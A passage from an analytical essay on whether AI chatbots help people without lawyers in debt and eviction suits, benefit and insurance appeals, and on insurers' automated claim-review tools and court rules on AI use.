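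The larger rise came in 2022, before almost anyone could have used ChatGPT, which was released a month before the year ended. The end of pandemic relief for borrowers explains that rise better than AI does. LVNV's growth also seems to come more from a business decision about how many debts to buy and sue on than from cheaper drafting.

Drafting was probably never the main cost of debt collection suits. Suppose a debt buyer pays a $225 court fee and $50 for staff and lawyers' time on each suit, wins half its suits, and collects half of what it wins. It collects a quarter of what it sues for on average, so it breaks even on a debt of $1,100. If AI cuts the $50 to $10, the buyer breaks even at $940. These figures are invented, but they show why cheaper drafting might add some small suits without greatly increasing the total. AI could save collectors more when the defendant answers the suit,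 because templates handle those cases badly.

### Who has a lawyer

The gap in representation is wide in most places. The Los Angeles figures below come from Stanford, the Dane County figures from EDDP, and the others from the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023). Some of the coalition's figures are several years old.

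| Eviction cases in | Landlords with a lawyer | Tenants with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, 2023 | 92% | 14% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 94% | 0% |
| Michigan | 83% | 5% |
| Massachusetts | 78% | 9% |
| New York City, before tenants had a right to a lawyer | 95% | 1% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, third quarter of 2025 | 36% | 12% |

As in Dane County, landlords do not always have a lawyer. Companies are more likely to have one because they generally cannot represent themselves in court. In the Massachusetts evictions that MassLandlords counted for December 2025, 98% of corporate landlords had a lawyer, compared with 47% of individuals. A tenant with a chatbot is much more evenly matched against an individual landlord, who may well be using one too, but individuals brought only 19% of these cases.

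People sued over debts are even less likely to have a lawyer. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that fewer than 4% do, compared with nearly all the companies that sue them.

### A debt case from summons to judgment

Suppose a bus driver in Los Angeles stopped paying a credit card in January 2021. The bank wrote off the account and sold it to a debt buyer, which sold it to another. In June 2025 the second buyer sues him for $3,400. California gives a creditor four years from the last payment to sue over such a debt, so the buyer is about five months too late.

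California also requires a debt buyer to document its claim. The complaint must state the balance at write-off, each company that has bought the debt since then, the date of the last payment, and the debtor's last known address. It must include a contract or a monthly statement showing that the debtor used the account. Before the court grants a default judgment, someone who knows the business records must swear to these facts. As of January 2023, only half the states required certain plaintiffs to file this kind of debt-specific information, according to LawAtlas (2024). Virginia and Washington passed new documentation laws in 2026.

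The summons gives the driver 30 days to respond. He has never heard of the company suing him, because his card came from a bank. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (2026), filing an answer costs at least $225, and to avoid the fee he has to complete another form, which may cover his income, bank accounts and car. Only about 5.5% of Californians sued over a debt file an answer. Of the remaining cases, 56% end in a default judgment.

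If the driver does nothing, the debt buyer asks for a default judgment and a court attorney checks the file. In Los Angeles, the attorney has about four minutes to check roughly 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements, and can easily miss the expired deadline in that time. If the judge signs the judgment, the buyer can take up to 20% of the driver's weekly pay.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, the court should have refused it outright, for example because the debt was too old or the buyer had not proved that it owned the debt. In another 10%, the buyer had asked for too much, and 32% had errors that the buyer should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none, although six had a fatal defect.

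A Connecticut study looks worse for the courts. In a random sample of 88 debt-buyer suits from 2021 and 2022, none met all the state's documentation rules, according to The Journalist's Resource, yet the buyers won most of them by default. The two studies used different standards, though. The Connecticut study counts a missing document against the buyer even if the debt is genuine and the amount is right, while the Los Angeles audit separates fatal defects from those the buyer could fix.

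A chatbot could change the driver's result at several points. If he photographed the papers, it could tell him that he has 30 days, that the company bought his old card debt, and that he can ask the court to waive the fee. It could also compare the last payment date with the filing date and suggest the defence that the debt is too old to sue on. The complaint has to state the last payment date, so he does not need to know that it matters. This makes laypeople's tendency to leave out important facts less of a problem here than in the employment case.

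If he had last paid in 2023, that defence would fail. He could still deny the claim and make the buyer prove that it owns the debt. A buyer that paid $140 for the account might not send a lawyer to trial over it. But a buyer that files thousands of suits might fight anyway to avoid a reputation for giving up, and AI makes fighting cheaper.

Many defendants owe the money and the company can prove it. Responding mainly gives these defendants a chance to bargain. Pew Charitable Trusts examined a sample of 400 cases in Missouri and Connecticut that ended in an agreement. In Missouri, 46% of defendants got the principal reduced, by 20% to 38%. In Connecticut, 43% did, by 20% to 30%. The sample leaves out defendants who answered but did not reach an agreement, and they may do worse.

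Responding to a debt lawsuit is not always worth the cost. In several states, about half of debt suits have historically been for less than $2,000. Someone who owes $1,500 and gets 20% off saves $300, but a $225 fee to respond would leave only $75 of that. OregonLawHelp's *Should I Respond to a Debt Lawsuit?* warns that a person who goes to court and loses may owe more, and that someone with no way to challenge the debt might consider not responding after talking to a lawyer. A person living on disability benefits may have no income that a collector can legally take. A chatbot that tells everyone to file an answer will therefore give some people bad advice, so it has to ask about income and fees first.

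### An eviction from notice to lockout

A tenant in Los Angeles owes $3,800 for two months' rent, and her heater has been broken since November. Her landlord serves a notice giving her three business days to leave or pay $3,950, which includes a $150 late fee. California courts treat a notice that demands more than the rent due as defective, so the landlord could lose the case because of the late fee.

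When the three days pass, the landlord's lawyer files an eviction suit. The tenant has ten business days to respond. Unlike the bus driver, she has a standard form with boxes for common defences, including a defective notice and failure to make repairs. A chatbot can explain the boxes and help her describe the heater, with the dates of her messages to the landlord. It can also find the late fee, but only if she gives it the notice and knows her rent.

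The chatbot also has to get the current law right. The deadline was five business days until January 2025, so an out-of-date answer would only make her hurry. Missing other changes could do more harm. Since 1 May 2026, private landlords in England can no longer evict tenants without giving a reason. A chatbot relying on older material could tell an English tenant that a no-fault notice is valid, and she might leave a home she could have kept.

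Stanford reports that in 2023, more than half of Los Angeles tenants facing eviction never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in default judgment. The other tenants who did not answer may have moved out, paid or reached an agreement.

If our tenant files an answer, the court must hold the trial within 20 days of a request for one. She may first meet the landlord's lawyer in the court corridor, where he offers to drop the unpaid rent if she leaves within 30 days. A chatbot could explain the agreement to her in a few minutes. It would struggle more to tell her whether this judge usually accepts repair defences, which she needs to know to decide whether to take the offer.

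In the courtroom she has to speak for herself, show the photographs, explain when she reported the heater and answer the lawyer's questions. Courts are unlikely to let software do this for her. In 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, played a New York appeals court a video of an AI-generated avatar making his argument, and the court stopped it within seconds. In the Massachusetts eviction study, tenants with full representation kept their homes about twice as often as those who could get help with paperwork, which suggests that the courtroom stage can matter a great deal.

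Winning may not keep her in her home either. If she wins because of the late fee, the landlord can serve a correct notice and start again, so she gains perhaps two months. If she wins because of the heater, the judge can reduce the rent she owes, say to $2,900, but she then has at most five days to pay it.

Most tenants facing eviction are short of money, which a chatbot cannot provide. In Dane County, 83% of households in eviction cases faced eviction solely for not paying rent. In Washington, DC, tenants owed a median of $4,851 when their landlords filed. Low-income families have an average of $210 left after rent, according to Hartley's *Preliminary Analysis* (2026). If that figure is monthly, such a family would need 23 months to clear the Washington debt if it put all of that money toward the debt and spent none on food. In Pennsylvania, two-thirds of judgments for landlords let the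 tenant stay by paying in full before the lockout, according to Housing Alliance of Pennsylvania's *Evictions After Covid*.

A chatbot that only slows down an eviction case may still help the tenant, because two extra months could be enough for her to get rent assistance, receive a tax refund or find another flat without a judgment on her record. However, the rent keeps accruing, and the landlord, who may be an individual with a mortgage, bears part of the cost.

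### Tools and cases so far

Several services help people answer these suits. SoloSuit, a company that prepares answers to debt suits, has helped process tens of thousands of answers across all 50 states, though that number does not show how the cases ended. In SoloSuit's guide to using AI, its head of engineering writes that drafting an answer with AI is safe only if a licensed attorney reviews it, because AI can miss local rules and the court may reject the document. The advice is sensible, but the company sells attorney-reviewed answers. California tenants can use the Tenant Power Toolkit, a free website that asks questions and prepares the answer form.

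In the Arizona study, still the best evaluation of this kind of tool, a self-help website that could fill in tenants' court answers made no overall difference to their cases. A chatbot that answers questions about a particular notice could do better.

NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in a Long Beach trailer park, had used ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool, to appeal her eviction. She won, avoiding about $55,000 in penalties and more than $10,000 in overdue rent. White had already lost in the trial court and was determined to continue, so her case would not otherwise have ended in default. Chatbots are also better suited to appeals than to eviction hearings, because most of the work in an appeal is written.

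Nicole Silverberg, who sued her former landlord in federal court in Las Vegas without a lawyer, did less well. She used ChatGPT and Grok, and the judge criticised her for citing cases that did not exist, according to *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*, the law firm DK Law's account of earlier Reuters reporting. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," she told Reuters. Because she was the one suing, Silverberg needed case law more than a tenant who ticks a box on an answer form does.

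Borrowers also use AI to resist lenders. In *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*, Briggett uses *Harris v. Pinnacle Bank*, a federal case in Mississippi, to warn lenders that more sophisticated filings from borrowers can make a loan harder and slower to enforce. He represents lenders, so he sees the delay as a drawback.

Tests of chatbots on housing law are few and mostly old. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup tested New York City's official chatbot for business owners, which told them that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers and could lock tenants out. Both are illegal there. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from yes-or-no questions about housing statutes in more than 50 American jurisdictions. Models did better when the researchers gave them the right statute, but standard search methods often failed to find it. Today's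 chatbots search more persistently, so these results probably understate what they can do. A useful new test would give current chatbots the same eviction notice, set in ten different states or countries, and check the deadline and defences in each reply.

### Whether more people are responding

If chatbots were leading many more defendants to respond, there should be more answers and fewer defaults. In federal courts, the number of cases in which only the defendant lacks a lawyer has fallen since ChatGPT's release. Shah and Levy expect chatbots to have a larger effect in state courts, but they are thinking mainly of people who want to sue. The lower barriers in state courts also help debt buyers.

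There is little state data on how often defendants answer lawsuits. A 2023 study of Los Angeles debt cases found that 6% of defendants responded. A 2024 report found 4% in Oregon, and Pew Charitable Trusts reported 5.5% for California in 2026. These numbers show no surge, but they come from different courts, and some of the cases may predate ChatGPT. In California evictions, a rise in answers since 2025 would be hard to attribute to AI because the state doubled the time tenants have to answer that year. The best evidence would be yearly answer rates, starting well before 2022, from one court whose rules had not changed.

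Even a large effect of AI might be hard to see in the default judgment rate. Of 100 Californians sued over a debt, between five and six answer, and about 53 have a default judgment entered against them. If AI doubled the number who answer, and the new answerers would otherwise have defaulted at the usual rate, default judgments would fall only to about 50, though the change could be worth thousands of dollars to the three people who avoided one.

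The main obstacle arises before a chatbot can help. Some people never receive the papers. Others do not recognise the plaintiff's name, assume that they have no defence, or are too overwhelmed to open another envelope. People who file cases have a reason to look for help because nothing happens until they act, but a defendant can lose by doing nothing. Wimmer notes in *How To Win a Debt a Lawsuit Against a Debt Collector*, a guide from the non-profit Upsolve, that defendants could have won many of the suits they lost by default. That is probably right, since nobody tested the claims, but in the Los Angeles audit only about one file in seven had a defect that should have defeated or reduced the claim. The true share is higher because the audit could not detect mistaken identity or papers that never arrived.

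Letting people sued over debt come to court without filing a written answer might bring in more of them than helping them with the paperwork. Only four states allow this for every kind of debt. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that January Advisors, a data consulting firm, estimated from Minnesota and Indiana cases that 5,000 to 12,400 more Californians would appear if their state did the same. AI assistance would also be simpler, because a chatbot could help defendants prepare what to say in court instead of guiding them through an answer and a fee waiver.

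AI can help people who never respond only if someone else uses it. The Los Angeles audit presents an assistant that checks a debt buyer's file against the legal requirements and points the reviewer to the relevant page. In a test with 66 law students, those using it caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, against 11 without it, and 9 of 11 claims that the court should have refused, against 8. The second difference is too small to mean much. The students had ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff get, so the benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller. A tool like this would have a good chance of catching the expired deadline in the bus driver's case even if he never opened the envelope.

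## Appeals against benefit and insurance decisions

When an official or insurer decides against a person over a benefit or an insurance claim, the decision stands unless she appeals, much as she can lose an eviction or debt case by ignoring a court paper. Few people appeal, although many who do win. The entry gap is therefore very large, and closing it mostly means reading a letter and answering it, which chatbots do well.

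### Answering a written decision

Suppose a British woman with severe depression claims Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. The Department for Work and Pensions gives her 6 points for daily living, and she needs 8 to get any money for it. She disputes only her score for preparing food, which was zero because she has no physical difficulty with it. The rules give 2 points to someone who needs prompting to cook, and her sister phones every evening to make sure she does.

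If a claimant photographs the decision letter, a chatbot can go through the activities one by one and ask what happens on a bad day. Chatbots do badly when users leave out important facts, but the letter lists the topics that matter, which makes it easier for the chatbot to ask the right questions.

A disability benefit claimant must first ask the department to reconsider its decision, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. The panel is usually a judge, a doctor and someone with experience of disability. They read the file beforehand and question the claimant themselves, and the department often sends nobody. This helps someone without a lawyer, but it also exposes inaccuracies in a letter drafted by a chatbot. If the letter says that she "cannot cook" and she tells the doctor that she made pasta last night, the panel may doubt the rest of her account.

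American disability hearings are similar. An administrative law judge questions the claimant, often with an expert on jobs present, and the Social Security Administration normally sends no lawyer to argue against her. Health insurance appeals usually have no hearing. The patient writes to the insurer, which reviews its own decision (an internal appeal). If it refuses again, she can often ask an independent reviewer to decide (an external appeal). If she has insurance through an employer and later sues, the judge will generally consider only the documents that the insurer had, so she may be unable to use a medical record that she left out of the appeal.

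In the Massachusetts trial of unemployment appeals, an offer of representation did not clearly increase claimants' chances of winning, perhaps because the examiner did much of a lawyer's job. By contrast, the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2017 that Social Security disability claimants with a representative won nearly three times as often as those without. But some of that difference comes from which cases the representatives accept, as it does in federal court.

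### How many people appeal and how many win

The most detailed insurance figures come from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where Americans buy their own health insurance. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, or 19% of the total, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF counted at least 262,982 appeals, about 0.3% of the denials. It reports that insurers upheld 66% of the decisions that people appealed, but its published counts imply 63%, so between 34% and 37% of appeals succeeded.

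Those claims were for treatment that had already happened. For some treatments, insurers require approval in advance, called prior authorisation. Employer Coverage's *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026) reports a later KFF analysis, which found that marketplace insurers refused an average of 18% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 43% of the refusals that people appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of older Americans on Medicare, insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that about 12% of these refusals led to an appeal and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, but these figures come from KFF.

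Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* reports that claimants won 60% of British social security appeals decided at tribunal hearings in January to March 2026. The official *Tribunal statistics quarterly October to December 2025* gives 58% for the previous quarter. In the United States, about half of disability cases at the hearing stage succeeded from 2019 to 2023, according to the Social Security Administration.

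| Decision | Period | Share that led to an appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace insurance, after treatment | 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% |
| Marketplace insurance, prior authorisation | 2025 | no figure | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2023 | about 12% | more than 80% |
| US disability benefits, at the hearing stage | 2019–2023 | no figure | about half |
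| UK social security, at a hearing | January to March 2026 | no figure | 60% |

The British figure leaves out people who win before the hearing. Between April 2020 and March 2025, the department changed decisions in the claimant's favour before a tribunal heard the case in 48% of appeals about reviews of existing PIP awards and 21% of appeals about new claims. These successful claimants only had to send in the appeal, so a chatbot that just gets someone to fill in the form on time could help a good deal, even if it is bad at arguing a case.

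### If more people appealed

If people appealed 1% of marketplace denials instead of 0.3%, insurers would receive 850,000 appeals a year. At a 34% success rate, 289,000 would succeed, about 200,000 more than now. This assumes that the additional appeals would be as strong as the current ones. If the additional appeals succeeded half as often, the increase would be about 100,000.

It is hard to say whether the new appeals would be weaker than today's. They may be, if the people who appeal now have the biggest bills, the clearest errors or a doctor willing to help. On the other hand, many people fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their claim. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of insured adults, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Marketplace customers made 5,881 external appeals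 in 2024, about 4% of the cases in which the insurer had refused a second time. People who don't know about external appeals could learn of them from almost any chatbot.

In Britain, people lodged 45,000 social security appeals in January to March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, according to Benefits and Work. The success rate at hearings rose from 59% to 60%, but this is only weak evidence that the extra appeals were just as strong. Claimants wait about eight months for a hearing, so the tribunals were mostly deciding appeals from the middle of 2025, and many of the new ones had not yet been heard.

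The 85 million denials also include many that are not worth appealing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5% were lack of medical necessity. An insurer may pay a corrected claim while the original still counts as denied. Insurers' contracts often bar in-network doctors from billing patients for denied claims, so some successful appeals would pay the doctor or hospital without saving the patient anything.

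### Insurers' claim-review systems

Insurers use software to screen claims, and patients have sued several of them over it. The two best-known cases concern different kinds of system.

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If the company's policy does not list that diagnosis as a reason for the procedure, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can approve the denial. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that doctors signed off denials in batches without looking at each patient's claim, and cite a ProPublica article that put the average review at 1.2 seconds. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna replies that the system speeds up approvals, that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing the procedure was necessary.

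The federal court in California has dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, for unpaid benefits, because nothing in their plans required Cigna to cover the treatment or ruled out a system like PxDx. It let two other claims proceed, under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 two of the six original plaintiffs remained, after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed a third whose claims had survived. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable under which arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action would run until March 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

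UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million earlier ones. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. According to Potter, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days.

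A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, said the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that staff do not use it to make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan.

Federal Medicare law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims. The remaining claims are narrow and rest on UnitedHealth's own documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and what savings it expected, but not the source code or underlying data. The plaintiffs must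 ask for class-action status by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess premiums that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs argue in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the company waited too long.

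The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, out of 1,000 denials, about two patients appealed and one or both won. Those two appeals are almost no evidence about the other 998 denials, because those patients' cases may have been much weaker. The Minnesota court's order cites better evidence of a change. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, but that doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

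Both lawsuits will take at least another year, and neither will establish how often the software is wrong. How rarely patients appeal may affect their disputes with insurers more than the software's accuracy does. An insurer that wrongly denies $1 million of claims has to pay at most about $3,000 if patients appeal 0.3% of them, and at most $100,000 if they appeal 10%. More appeals would make careless denials more expensive, which would also protect patients who never appeal. An insurer could respond by reviewing claims more carefully or by automating its replies to appeals.

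### Automated decisions by public agencies

Government agencies can make the same mistake without any profit motive. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without a person looking at the file. The state later checked more than 22,000 of these fully automated findings and reversed 93%. Unlike the 90% in the UnitedHealth complaint, this is close to a true error rate, because the state did not limit its check to people who had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state began taking their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

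A chatbot could have explained the accusation and drafted the appeal, but only for people who had received the notice. People who had not received it needed somebody to check the decision before it took effect.

Medicare's WISeR programme, which began in January 2026 in six states, is testing private companies' AI to help decide prior authorisation requests for certain services. A clinician has to approve each refusal, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to refuse. KFF notes that little information about the technology is public.

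### Tools that write appeal letters

Several services now use AI to write insurance appeals. Claimable charges about $40 per appeal, while Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health offer them free. A general chatbot can do much the same if the patient gives it the right documents.

An insurer might refuse to cover a scan because the patient has not first tried another treatment, such as six weeks of physiotherapy. An AI tool can read the denial letter, find the insurer's policy, look for the physiotherapy dates in her records and write a letter comparing them with the policy's requirement. This is easier than drafting a lawsuit because the insurer has already identified what is missing. However, she has to trust the service with her medical records, and the federal health privacy rules that bind her doctor and insurer generally don't apply to consumer chatbots.

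Claimable has advertised a success rate above 80%, compared with 34% to 37% for marketplace claims. But more than 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals in 2023 also succeeded, and nearly all of those predate such tools. Claimable's rate would probably be above average even if the AI added nothing, because its customers, unlike the average patient, care enough about a denial to pay for a letter, and the company began with a limited list of drugs and conditions for which it knew the arguments. There seems to be no independent study of any of these services.

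The best indirect evidence comes from Shin and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted complaints to the US consumer finance regulator were more likely to win relief. An insurance appeal is more like one of those complaints than like a lawsuit, since no opposing lawyer replies. But an insurer's reviewer mostly checks whether the file meets a written rule, so including the right document should matter more than writing clearly.

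Patients also have allies that litigants lack, because doctors and hospitals want the insurer to pay and their staff often appeal on the patient's behalf. KFF expects AI tools to help these providers too, by catching administrative errors and predicting whether an insurer will pay before they submit a claim. If those tools work, patients may benefit most from having fewer claims denied.

### Why self-representation fell in Social Security suits

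A claimant who loses at every stage inside the Social Security Administration can sue in federal court. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share of these cases fell by 2.31 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, while the national share rose. This suggests that AI is not encouraging people to sue without a lawyer in every kind of case. The study offers some tentative reasons for the fall. Monthly benefits can be worth a lot of money, which makes a lawyer more attractive, the law is specialised, and lawyers may be easier to find for some kinds of case than others.

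A claimant usually pays her lawyer nothing up front. If she wins, the lawyer can take up to 25% of the back payments, and the government often covers the fee when a judge sends the case back to the agency, which happens in roughly half of cases. A lawyer improves her chances and costs little unless she wins, so a chatbot would probably have to be very good to persuade her to file alone.

AI saves a claimant almost no work in filing a Social Security complaint in federal court, because the complaint is already simple. Since 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, federal rules have allowed it to contain little more than the claimant's name, the decision being appealed and the type of benefit, and the court notifies the agency. The hard part comes later, when the claimant has to show from a file of hundreds of pages that the judge at her hearing made a legal error.

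These points explain why the share of self-represented litigants didn't rise, but not why it fell. AI may have helped the lawyers more. They write many similar briefs for limited fees, so a tool that reads a medical file quickly would let them accept cases they used to turn away. Those claimants would otherwise have represented themselves or not gone to court, and in both cases the share would fall. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, AI has improved access to the courts here by making legal representation cheaper to provide, and counting self-represented litigants would not show that improvement.

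### AI-written complaints and longer waits

British public bodies say AI is increasing the number and length of the letters they have to answer. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* (November 2026) described councils and caseworkers struggling, without extra budget, to handle complaints that cite irrelevant or nonexistent sources. Ceredigion council in Wales changed its complaints policy in response to such complaints (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Schools receive long complaints that confidently misstate the law, and answering them takes up senior teachers' time, according to CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*.

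Freedom of information requests, which let anyone ask a public body for its records, show a similar pattern. In May 2026 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published advice on handling AI-written requests (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*, 2026). Public bodies had told the ICO about requests that were "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*.

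In the broadest count, AI governance researchers Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan found 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in requests or claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. The count shows that the complaint is widespread, but it relies on what these bodies and observers believe. Overstretched councils have a reason to blame chatbots, and few can tell how many people would have written without them.

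The number of benefit appeals has risen sharply, but *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, from the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies, attributes much of the growth in tribunal appeals generally to more people applying for benefits and other rights. The tribunals have also been deciding fewer cases. In January to March 2026 they closed 28,000 social security appeals, 6% fewer than a year earlier, and received 45,000 new ones.

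Whatever the cause, social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 at the beginning of 2013. If the woman with depression should be getting about £75 a week, she goes without roughly £2,600 while she waits. She gets the money if she wins, but by then she may have fallen behind on her rent.

Extra appeals lengthen the wait for everyone behind them. At 28,000 cases a quarter, each additional 1,000 appeals adds about three days, so 10,000 hopeless appeals would add about a month. Strong appeals add as much, and a tribunal should not discourage those. A complaints body quoted by The MJ, a British magazine for local government, says AI is making some complaints more complex than they need to be, which affects how quickly it can look at them. A short, accurate letter would be better for both the claimant and the other people in the queue, and a chatbot can write one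 if asked.

The charity mySociety argues in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that many public services have always relied on the effort involved to keep demand down, and that they may now add obstacles without thinking them through. A strict length limit or a ban on AI-written letters would barely affect a retired solicitor, but it could stop someone who finds formal letters hard to write. Local Government Lawyer says AI can help such people most.

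## Court rules, court-run tools and legal aid

Courts that receive more and longer filings can restrict them, process them faster, or help people write better ones. States also decide who may give legal advice, which could limit what a chatbot may tell a tenant. Several of these measures apply equally to both sides but burden a person without a lawyer more than her opponent.

### Disclosing and certifying AI use

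Courts or bar associations in 38 American states have issued policies, rules or guidance on AI for legal professionals, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The requirements often depend on the individual judge. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Other judges want a certification. One order listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray requires everyone who contributed to a filing to sign a statement that they independently checked it for accuracy and that it cites no fictitious cases.

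The employer's lawyer can comply with the order by adding a sentence, because the firm has to check its citations anyway. Our pregnant worker first has to discover that the order exists, perhaps on the judge's page of the court's website. She can look up every case, but she may not notice that a real one fails to support her argument. If she signs the certification anyway, the employer's lawyer can accuse her of making a false statement as well as citing a case badly. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a working paper by a subcommittee that advises the state's courts on AI and people without lawyers, recommends that verification rules not assume people have access to Westlaw or can analyse case law.

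Guo's *AI Court Rules Tracker* notes that some rules treat Westlaw and Lexis differently from other AI. Under a rule that exempts them, a lawyer could draft a motion with Westlaw's AI and disclose nothing, while the worker would have to state on page one that she used ChatGPT. A judge might then read her filing more sceptically, even though the two tools may be about equally accurate.

The R Street Institute opposes disclosure rules because lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. Federal Rule 11 puts a similar duty on people without lawyers, but many of them have never heard of it, so an AI rule can at least warn them that chatbots invent cases. A plain notice on the court's complaint form would warn more people without exposing them to a new penalty. A complete ban on AI would be the most lopsided rule, because an employer's lawyer could give the drafting to a colleague, while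 a worker without a lawyer would have to do it alone.

### Length limits and filing restrictions

Lawyers also file too much. Jacob Waage, chief judge of a court in Frederiksberg, Denmark, says a small dispute over something like a faulty car should need a summary of claims of three or four pages, but he now sees up to 120, with long accounts of earlier judgments and passages on human rights (Colliander 2026, *120 sidor om en trasig bil*). Danish judges suspect AI is the cause and warn that hearings could take 50% longer. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins 2026) reports that three appeal judges in Florida criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

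A page limit applies to both sides, but it probably favours the person without a lawyer, because her opponent can usually produce more good pages. It is also easy to meet, since a chatbot can shorten a draft in seconds, but the chatbot may cut the wrong part. If the worker asks for 20 pages instead of 40, it may keep its legal citations and drop the manager's remark, and she may not realise that the remark mattered most.

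Filing restrictions fall almost entirely on people without lawyers, because a lawyer would usually refuse to keep bringing hopeless claims. TechSpot describes Donald Sauve, from Minnesota, who sought $275,000 from a state judge, his former wife and her lawyer. A court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month for lack of jurisdiction. Three months later he used ChatGPT and Claude to file a neatly typed complaint with 50 additional documents. AI made his second attempt far more work for everyone else, but TechSpot does not report that it fixed the jurisdiction problem.

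Restricting someone like Sauve after repeated baseless filings is better than a general rule against long or AI-drafted complaints, because it leaves everyone else free to sue. English judges can make a civil restraint order, which requires the litigant to get a judge's permission before filing again, so a good claim can still go ahead. The Florida order in *Gutierrez* required a lawyer's signature, which blocks even a good claim if no lawyer will take the case.

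### Chatbots in the hearing room

On 30 November 2026 Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in southern Illinois, barred the use of AI while presenting arguments in her courtroom. Earlier that month, Tom Applewhite, a lawyer in an employment case, had consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all her questions. She found that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*), but did not sanction him. Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

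The argument for the ban is strong for lawyers. Their clients pay them to know the case, and a lawyer reading answers from a phone has no time to check them. Applying the same rule to people without lawyers takes away the only help they have in the room. A tenant may have no answer when the judge asks her about a defective notice. English courts usually let someone without a lawyer bring a "McKenzie friend", who sits beside them, takes notes and quietly gives advice but normally may not address the judge. A chatbot on the tenant's phone could do much the same. It might give wrong answers, but so might a friend, and the judge can still question her about the facts.

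### Workload

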